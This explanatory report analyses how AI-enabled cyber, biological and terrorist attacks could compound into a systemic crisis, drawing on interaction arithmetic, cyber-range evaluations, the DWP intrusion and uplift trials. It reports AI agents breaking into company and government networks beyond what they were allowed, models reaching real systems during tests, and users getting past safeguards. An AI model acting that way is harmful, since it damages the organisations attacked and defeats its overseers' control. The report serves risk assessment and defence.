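# How separate AI-enabled attacks could compound into a systemic crisis

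## What it means for separate harms to compound

Harms compound when together they do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have taken up this idea because AI systems, above all the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help terrorists, criminals and states carry out attacks. Most of these attacks would be discrete harms, meaning single, bounded events with their own cause, victims and recovery, such as a break-in at one company's computers or a small outbreak of disease. The researchers worry that enough discrete harms, close enough together, could produce a systemic crisis, in which several essential services or institutions fail at once and normal emergency response cannot restore them.

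In an invented example, a city suffers two attacks in the same month. In one, criminals lock the hospital network's computers with ransomware, malicious software that makes files unusable until the victim pays. Staff go back to paper, the network closes some of its beds, and delayed treatment kills 20 people. In the other, someone releases a pathogen and 500 people become ill enough to need a hospital bed. One in ten of them dies even with treatment, so the outbreak alone kills 50. Adding the two gives 70 deaths.

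But that sum assumes that all 500 patients get the beds they would have had in an ordinary month. Suppose that the crippled network can take only 300. Those 300 still die at a rate of one in ten, which makes 30 deaths. Among the 200 whom the hospitals turn away, four in ten die, which makes 80. With the 20 deaths from the ransomware itself, the total comes to 130. The gap between 130 and 70 is the interaction effect, I:

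$$I = D(A \text{ and } B) - D(A) - D(B) = 130 - 20 - 50 = 60$$

D stands for damage, counted here in deaths, but any unit works if it stays the same throughout, such as money or days without service. Harms compound when I is positive. The 60 extra people would have survived either attack alone. They die because both attacks draw on the same response capacity, which is the people, equipment and money available to contain and repair harm. The result also depends on recovery time, which is how long the hospital network takes to return to normal. If the network had been running again before the first patients arrived, the value of I would have been close to zero.

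The interaction effect can also be negative. A cyberattack on offices that an outbreak has already emptied does less damage than the same attack in a normal week.

It is hard to attribute the 60 deaths to either attack. Preventing the ransomware would have saved 80 people, four times the number it would have killed alone, and preventing the outbreak would have saved 110. The two figures add up to 190, more than the 130 people who died, because both include the same 60 people. A city that based its hospital security budget on the 20 deaths from ransomware alone would spend too little.

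How much any of this matters depends on how often the attacks coincide. If p(A) and p(B) are the chances of each attack in a given month, and p(A and B) is the chance of both, the expected damage is

$$p(A)\,D(A) + p(B)\,D(B) + p(A \text{ and } B)\,I$$

If each attack has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a given month and the two are independent, both happen in one month out of a hundred on average. The expected damage is then 2 + 5 + 0.6 = 7.6 deaths a month, where the 0.6 comes from the interaction. If the same group always launches both together, the interaction term rises to 6 and the total to 13. A large interaction effect is therefore a modest problem when attacks are rare and independent, but a serious one when something makes them happen together. That could be a deliberate plan or a common cause, such as a shared weakness, tool or supplier that makes several failures likely at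 the same time.

Harms that occur together do not always compound. In the first of three cases, they only coincide. If ransomware shuts down a hospital network in Portugal the same week an outbreak begins in Japan, each country deals with its own emergency, and I is about zero.

Sometimes harms with separate causes worsen one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example. After an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan, in May 2024, a video circulated in which an AI-generated newsreader reported on it. CSIS warns that fabricated reports of this kind can set off riots, panic or retaliatory attacks while the facts are still unclear. The attack is harmful on its own, and it also gives the video most of its audience.

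The remaining case is a cascade, a sequence in which one system's failure causes failures in systems that depend on it. For example, an attack on a power grid stops the pumps that supply a town with water, and the town's hospital, which has its own generator, then has to close because it has no water. How far the failure spreads depends on coupling, the degree to which one system needs another in order to work. There is only one attack in this example, and the water shortage would not have happened without it, so all the damage belongs in the formula's D(A) term and there is no separate D(B) to subtract.

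### From several harms to catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a decline in humanity's prospects from which it never recovers. On the decisive hypothesis, abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligent AI system, either kill everyone or cause an unrecoverable decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller and less severe disruptions build on each other. They gradually weaken resilience, the ability of systems to keep their essential functions under attack and restore the rest quickly, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The trigger can be modest if the systems it hits are already weak enough.

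The contrast is partly one of definition. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Anyone who adopts that definition excludes compounding harms before looking at any evidence. Kasirzadeh's own hypothesis relies on critical thresholds, past which a society is too fragile to absorb the next shock, but the paper expressly leaves setting those thresholds to other work. Without them, it is difficult to tell a society approaching collapse from one that will recover after a run of bad years.

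Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, comes closer to the arithmetic above. A polycrisis is a cluster of harms whose interactions make the whole worse than the sum of its parts, and Bales divides the argument that AI will lead to one into three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause harm in several ways that it is natural and useful to consider separately.
- INTERACTION: the harm from all of them operating together will be much greater than the sum of the harms each would do in isolation.
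- CATASTROPHE: the total, interactions included, will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The words "natural and useful" in the first claim rule out arbitrarily dividing one harm into many. Bales gives the example of counting Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's disinformation as two harms. Dividing harms this way would also create spurious interaction effects. A single piece of ransomware that strikes forty hospitals is one discrete harm with forty victims, and if the fortieth hospital suffers more because the other thirty-nine cannot take its patients, that is a feature of one large attack. The second claim extends the interaction formula to any number of harms and replaces "greater" with "much greater". Bales notes that it requires care in attributing effects to each harm, to avoid double counting.

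A case in which one harm was nearly sufficient by itself would still satisfy the third claim, because Bales does not require the interactions to make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe. The discussion concentrates, however, on cases where interactions matter a good deal. Bales aims to show that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study, but does not predict it or give it a probability, much as NASA's engineers list the ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. The argument is conditional on three assumptions that Bales states but does not defend: no single actor comes to dominate the world, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Bales also mostly sets aside the ways in which AI could help defenders.

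Both philosophers also consider many harms besides attacks. Kasirzadeh sorts the social risks of AI into seven groups, one of which is malicious use, including cyberattacks and armed drones. The others cover manipulation and misinformation, leaks of private data, discrimination, surveillance, job losses, and the energy that AI training consumes. Bales lists cyberattacks and biological weapons alongside surveillance, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. Their argument that harms interact draws on all of these. Attacks alone provide fewer harms to combine, so we can't assume that the same conclusion applies to them. However, a person can choose when an attack happens, which isn't true of unemployment.

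The threshold for a systemic crisis is also far lower than the one either philosopher sets for an existential catastrophe. A country whose hospitals, payments and water supply all failed for two months would have been through a systemic crisis even if everything worked again a year later. An existential catastrophe, by definition, allows no such recovery. Most of the mechanisms by which attacks could compound are relevant to systemic crises, and evidence for them is, by itself, weak evidence about existential catastrophe.

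Most actual attacks have been far below both. Bales cites WannaCry, ransomware that spread through Britain's National Health Service in 2017 and cost it £92 million. That is a large sum for a health service, but only about an eighth of the $1 billion threshold used in some recent work for a "major" AI-enabled attack.

### Who the attackers might be

Separate attacks can compound even if no attacker wants them to. Criminals attack for money, states for advantage over other states, and terrorists for fear and publicity. Few of them would want a general breakdown. A ransomware gang, for example, needs banks that work and victims who can pay. But a gang and a terrorist cell that have never heard of each other can still strike the same city in the same month. Some incidents have no human attacker at all. Pazzanese (2026) recounts in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that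 during 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into hundreds of company and government networks in Australia and the United States. The agents belonged to Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Uplift is the increase in what a human attacker can do with AI compared with other available help, such as a search engine or a textbook. The historical record gives reason to doubt the expectation that uplift would be most dramatic for terrorists. According to *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, terrorists in the years after September 11, 2001 only experimented with crude weapons of mass destruction that killed few people.

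According to CSIS, terrorist groups are conservative because they are short of money and under constant pressure, and a failed experiment can expose a network or get its members killed. They therefore stay with what works. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. CSIS expects groups to adopt AI as it spreads through ordinary software, with an effect "cumulative rather than revolutionary", strongest in propaganda, recruitment and fraud. It predicts that AI will make lower-level actors modestly more competent in operations, but that sophisticated attacks will not rise dramatically. It accepts that AI could help with technical bottlenecks in biological weapons, but says a chatbot cannot supply other requirements, including laboratories, materials and the practical skill that comes from handling them. CSIS also expects AI to strengthen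 counterterrorism.

Two months earlier, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* similarly judged that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical. CSIS quotes a line from it, so the two judgements are not wholly independent.

Since then, the evidence on how terrorists use AI has improved, and it points to faster adoption. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's factions in northeast Nigeria. *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (HSToday) reports that Juelich found both main factions using AI to support their weapons work, plan tactics, keep operations secure and review missions. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the groups had set up dedicated units and trained members to use chatbots (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). In *Terrorists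 Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the former members say this began years ago. Juelich held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, so the chatbots they describe were earlier and weaker than today's.

These are recollections by former members, and they are better evidence that the group used AI than of what effect it had. Nobody has shown how many more people Boko Haram killed because of AI. The interviews also concern an insurgency that uses conventional weapons. They do count against the idea that terrorists use AI mostly for propaganda. They are more consistent with the rest of the CSIS assessment, since "cumulative" would describe a group getting somewhat better at what it already does.

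Analysts disagree over how far such improvement can go. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, that better access to information can overcome them, and that lone attackers and small cells may therefore gain a lot. CSIS also attributes failures to bad logistics, along with stress and inexperience, but concludes that AI cannot remove these constraints. Each seems partly right, since a chatbot can correct a technical mistake but cannot keep an attacker calm or supply materials. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, covertly tested common AI platforms for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, and obtained viable attack plans. This shows that planning is getting easier, but it does not settle whether AI makes attacks easier to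 carry out.

Modest increases in several components of risk can multiply into a large one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each success. For illustration, if AI raised each of the three by 20 percent, expected harm would rise by 73 percent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). This increase is in the harm from one kind of attack and involves no interaction between different attacks, but more frequent successes also mean more chances for two of them to overlap. The paper itself uses verbal ratings, and finds a "realistic possibility", with low confidence, that AI-enabled coordination will increase all three quantities. It treats biological terrorism as especially uncertain. Coordination matters most here because attackers who can coordinate can also arrange to strike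 together.

The most specific forecasts come from the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Juelich and others published at Harvard on October 15, 2026. In a pre-mortem, people assume that a failure has happened and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. Here, those decisions are mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

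Casper told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, figures the group took from the definitions of critical incidents and risks in certain AI laws. Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or cyber, since AI companies and government institutes already test for those dangers. The attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed-weight model with poor safeguards. An open-weight model's developer has published its parameters, so anyone can run and alter it, while people can reach a closed-weight model only through the developer's service.

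A threshold for single events suits a forecast of the first such event, but it would be a poor way to detect compounding. Ten attacks that each killed 40 people would never cross it. Neither would the ransomware attack in the invented city, which kills 20 people on its own and accounts for 80 deaths when an outbreak is already under way.

*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) relays an *Axios* story from October 2026 which reports that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a major event they expect within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Lawson, who writes on cybersecurity policy, argues that American debates about cybersecurity have followed this pattern for thirty years, always treating catastrophe as inevitable and citing the worry of serious people as evidence that the danger is real. The criticism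 is fair, since the companies' worry is weak evidence and a long run of failed predictions should lower confidence in the next one. However, it does not settle whether attackers' abilities have changed in the meantime, which depends on what the models can do.

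## What AI changes about cyberattacks

How far AI-enabled cyberattacks can compound depends on how often attackers strike, how many people can carry out attacks, how many targets they hit at once, and how severe each attack is. Frequency has an outsized effect. In the invented city, ransomware and the outbreak each had a 10% chance of happening in a given month. If AI doubled both chances, expected deaths from the attacks separately would double from 7 to 14 a month. But the chance of both happening in the same month would quadruple from 1% to 4%, and so would the expected deaths from their interaction, from 0.6 to 2.4 a month.

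### How often: the price of an attack

The scarcity of skilled intruders has always limited how often anyone could attack a well-defended network. Automation replaces many of their working hours with computing time, which is cheap and easy to buy more of. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has measured what such an attack now costs. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can take control of them without human help.

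*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, 2026, gave the results for AISI's hardest range to date. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design. The work took five months. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders left no deliberate weak route for models to find, and they followed many standard defensive practices, so a model had to discover any way through for itself.

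OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI thinks more time or different prompting might have helped it. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in the headlines came from the fastest run, which cost about $50.

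Eight months earlier, the best result had been on a much easier range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. AISI also estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated last November that this length was doubling every 8 months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February. The change raises the implied growth over a year from about threefold to about sixfold.

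Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent (0.78 to the twelfth power is about 0.05), which is still very high. The larger uncertainty is that all the runs were on one network, Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes how it differed from a real company's network. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and remove them. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold inside the network would be.

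A real attack has to succeed at more stages than that:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{gets in}) \times P(\text{takes control once in}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it})$$

Zero Energy measured the middle term, which was close to 1 for these models. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker gets into one network in five and that half of the security teams fail to stop the intrusion. Each attempt then has a one in ten chance of success. At $168 an attempt, each success would cost about $1,700. An attacker willing to hit any company could easily afford that, but a spy who needs one particular company's secrets would probably fail. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes a test may be able to do more than the test required.

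### How many can attack

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse to help with hacking, so its results apply to people who can get a model this strong without those safeguards. OpenAI gives a more permissive version only to approved security users. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick GPT-6 Astra, with its public protections, into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent overstates an attacker's chances, because a long attack needs many answers and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

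OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its risk scale, and AISI says its own results support the rating. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

The developer of an open-weight model has no such control after release, because users can remove its safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months previously. If that lag held, a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could become available to download between about March and June 2027. But AISI warned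 that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jumps closed models had made since February.

Attackers are already using weaker models. They combine cheap open-weight models, or models bought through illegal resellers, with "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let a model plan an intrusion and operate ordinary security tools. Security professionals wrote these frameworks to test their clients' defences. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups both use one of them, and it was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

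The NCSC thinks the tools these agents use give attackers no capability they could not already have had. But it says the frameworks still provide "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run in large numbers. They mainly add labour, so a group that knew how to break into a network but could attempt only a few break-ins a month can now attempt many.

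### How many targets at once

A team of human hackers can concentrate on only a few networks at a time, but an attacker with enough money can run a hundred copies of an AI system as easily as one. If the copies all look for the same common security mistakes, they will tend to succeed in many places in the same week. These attacks are not independent, even if the victims are otherwise unconnected, because the same mistakes made them possible.

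*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published in November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, the incidents involved automated attempts on organisations' internet-facing services in quick succession. Some caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold from which people or AI agents could continue the attack. The weaknesses were all familiar ones, such as forgotten keys, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes. The NCSC believes that standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

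The same pattern appeared by accident in the summer, when AI companies' own models reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of the models got in by basic means.

Defenders who are looking can easily detect all this activity. That makes the absence of a security team in AISI's test more important, because at the median pace, alert staff would have had 15.4 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra at work. The NCSC cautions that future frameworks may be stealthier.

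AI-assisted attacks have probably increased, given how cheap the tools are, but the published figures don't show by how much. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that the NCSC had logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). That is more than six times the monthly average for that period, but the number of attacks could still be small if there were only a handful before. Investigators have also just learned to recognise these frameworks, so they will find them more often. When the NCSC launched its annual review on November 3, experts had not yet observed a rise in attacks to match the flood of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two accounts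 are compatible if AI took over part of the work in attacks that would have happened anyway.

### How severe: the attack on Britain's benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, spends more than any other British government department. On Thursday, November 26, 2026, it took online services down after finding an intruder's activity in its systems. DWP (2026) announced the next day that it had done so as a precaution, was working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to restore the services, and would make regular benefit and pension payments as normal.

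ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) reported that the department on Saturday confirmed a deliberate cyberattack, which it described as an attempt to gain unauthorised access. The online services were still down on Monday, when Burnham and the Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, spoke to MPs.

The online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that millions of people claim, came back on Wednesday, December 2, six days after the shutdown. The platform returned in phases and access was patchy, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Online services for pensions and for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, were still offline that day. Jobcentres and telephone lines stayed open. DWP said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost, although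 some affected systems held personal data.

This was a small harm by the standards of a systemic crisis, largely because the payments continued. If they had stopped, people would have struggled to pay for rent and food within days. The department caused the outage itself to limit the damage, and its length depended on how quickly staff could confirm that each system was safe. An attacker can therefore interrupt a service for a week without destroying anything, if the intrusion is alarming enough. Faster attacks do not shorten that recovery time, and during it the department is less able to cope if something else goes wrong.

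The public evidence that AI played a part is thin. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham first said the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack using AI tools, but later in the same answer said the government was confirming it. Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools, and McFadden said the department "believed" they were used. By December 1, the government had not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment, and Burnham had not explained whether AI helped human hackers or carried out the attack by itself.

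Speed alone is weak evidence that the attackers used AI, since hackers used fast automated tools long before language models existed. Investigators may well have stronger evidence, such as records that match a known framework, and may have good reason to keep it private for now. Until they publish it, the attack is useful for studying how a large public service copes with an intrusion, but provides little evidence of what AI adds to one.

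### Harder targets and physical systems

AI may make attacks more severe by letting attackers break into systems that used to be too difficult for them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested the model on problems involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 39 percent on the hard problems and 63 percent on the easy ones, compared with 17 percent and 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" problems, so these models may still be unable to break into the best-protected systems on their own.

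Attackers' goals also limit severity. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals much, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Much of what they want is information. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes an espionage operation, which Anthropic disrupted, in which AI agents found weaknesses, moved through victims' networks and analysed what they collected. Such an operation can seriously harm a country without interrupting any services. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so its language about the end of an era warrants some caution.

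The severity of an attack on a power or water company depends greatly on how far the intruder gets. An attack on a water company's office network can stop billing while the pumps keep running. To stop the pumps, the intruder usually has to reach the industrial control systems that operate them, or frighten the company into shutting them down. Hospitals are more exposed, because losing access to records can harm patients even when all the medical equipment works.

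AISI has tested this further step only in simulation. Its Cooling Tower range imitates an industrial control system, and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This shows that AI models can in principle attack industrial systems, but it is weaker evidence about a real plant, where operators can notice strange behaviour and can often run equipment by hand. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. The DWP attack did not reach systems of this kind. It took down websites, which the department could replace with telephones and offices.

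### Whether defenders gain from the same tools

Defenders have AI too. A model that finds flaws for an attacker will find the same flaws for the company that wrote the software, which can then repair them for every customer at once. There is good evidence that this is happening. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. For several months, repairs grew at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. If that had continued, AI would have made most networks safer.

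The NCSC nevertheless expects attackers to gain more, at least in the short term. Its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argues this in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, starting from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker can let an AI agent try anything, because the victim bears the damage if it crashes a server. A defender who gives an agent the same freedom may take down the company's own payroll. Somebody has to approve each change, pay for it and find a time when the system can be offline. Futurescot reports that the agency thinks AI agents will eventually be able to find weaknesses and contain intruders at machine speed, but Chismon says autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

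This is an argument about timing, and a simple formula shows what it depends on. Suppose that a new model can find a certain flaw almost immediately. Defenders get the model L days before attackers do, and a particular machine receives the repair R days after defenders get the model. The machine is then exposed for

$$E = \max(0,\; R - L)$$

days. If defenders have a lead of 150 days, which is within the range AISI found for open-weight models, a company that takes 60 days to install the repair is never exposed. One that takes 400 days is exposed for 250. And if attackers get past the safeguards on the day of release, L is zero and even the 60-day company is exposed for 60.

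Access determines L, which is the reason to give defenders early access to new models. Early access helps only defenders who have the staff to act on what the models find. A software company can use a model on its own code the same afternoon it gets access, but a small hospital has to wait for its suppliers.

How quickly organisations repair flaws determines R. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", in which AI exposes many hidden flaws in quick succession and everyone has to update at once, according to The Record. After the Zero Energy result, the agency went further and advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install repairs within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. For many this is unrealistic, because updates need testing and a faulty one can cause an outage.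 Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which increases the risk to anyone slow to install it.

Old equipment is the hardest case because when a manufacturer no longer issues repairs for a machine, R has no upper limit, and giving defenders a head start won't protect it. The owner can only replace the machine or isolate it. The NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed in this way, and the government is among them. In January 2026 it admitted that its approach to its own cybersecurity had failed, and that it could not meet its target of securing every government organisation against known weaknesses by 2030.

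## What AI changes about biological attacks

In AISI's tests, an AI model carried out a whole intrusion by itself. A chatbot can't do the same with a biological attack, because much of the work is physical. Someone has to want to cause mass harm with disease, and go on wanting it for months. That person needs to know how, obtain the material, have enough laboratory skill to use it, and release the result so that people fall ill. As with an intrusion, the chance of success is the product of the stages:

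$$P = P(\text{intent}) \times P(\text{knowledge}) \times P(\text{material}) \times P(\text{skill}) \times P(\text{release})$$

Each term is the chance of completing a stage after completing the earlier ones. If all five are 50 percent, an attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5 to the fifth power). If AI raises two of them, such as knowledge and skill, to 80 percent, the chance of success rises to 8 percent (0.8² × 0.5³).

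That is a large increase, but how much it matters depends on the links AI has not affected. If the chance of a successful release were 1 percent instead of 50, the same help would raise the total from 0.06 to 0.16 percent, and if release were impossible, the help would make no difference. The gain from helping with any one link is also limited by how likely that link already was to succeed. Raising a link's chance of success from 50 to 100 percent only doubles the total, while raising it from 5 to 100 percent multiplies the total by twenty. Much of the argument about AI and biology is therefore about which link has been stopping people.

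Lack of intent may be one constraint on biological attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet such attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, carried out with contaminated letters in 2001, killed five people. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it gives someone who wants to hurt people no particular reason to choose disease. The article lists developments that could change this, including automated laboratories that require less skill to use and economic upheaval that leaves more people with a grievance.

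The fact that few people want to kill on a large scale is less reassuring if many more people become able to do it. Suppose one person in a million would use disease to kill on that scale. Among 100,000 people with the ability, the expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI extended the ability to 10 million people, the expected number would be 10. This is why most research on uplift has concentrated on novices.

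### What the trials found

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The test did not measure whether an untrained person could use such a model to do anything.

Two studies from February 2026 tried to find out, one at a desk and the other in a laboratory. The desk study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The study recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for the written questions, and 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience for the longer computer-based tasks. Participants had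 up to 13 hours for some tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

The laboratory trial had a very different result. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran it with Active Site, a group that runs experiments on AI and biology, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together stand in for building a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team chose its measures in advance, assigned people at random, and kept the investigators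 from knowing who had AI.

Hong and colleagues report that 5.2 percent of the AI group (four people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (five people). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about three times in four.

With only nine successes, the result is compatible with AI having roughly doubled the completion rate or having reduced it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller steps, which suggests a positive trend. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. Overall, AI probably gave a modest benefit, and the models tested are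 now well over a year old.

### Why paper and laboratory differ

A written test mainly measures the knowledge link. In the laboratory, a novice also has to notice when something looks wrong and have steady enough hands to fix it. Researchers call this know-how tacit knowledge, and people usually acquire it by watching and practising. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey such skills better than text.

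The laboratory result also depended on completing a chain of tasks. A participant who completed four tasks and failed the fifth counted as a failure, so the final figure could hide moderate gains on some tasks if one hard task still stopped nearly everybody. Novices may also not know what to ask. In the desk study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which means the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. The gap between the two studies might shrink as users improve, even if the models do not.

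Some researchers think tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a December 2025 paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments underestimate the danger by assuming that the work depends on skills nobody can put into words. They point to people without formal training who completed difficult technical projects from written instructions. They break the development of a biological weapon into elements that text can describe and check whether models describe them accurately. They conclude that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons".

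Brent and McKelvey circulated a first version of their paper in June 2025, just as the laboratory trial was beginning. They examined whether the guidance was correct, but not whether people could follow it, which the trial tested. About 95 percent of the participants with AI did not finish. That result counts against the word "capable", at least for novices with eight weeks and the models of that summer. It does not address Brent and McKelvey's other complaint, that the usual benchmarks overlook help to people who already have some skill.

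In October, the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio addressed the same question in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al., 2026). The seven researchers, who have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives this some support, because five people with only the internet to help them completed every core task. But the organisers gave them a laboratory and a lawful reason to be in it. An attacker would have to arrange laboratory access and materials alone, without attracting attention.

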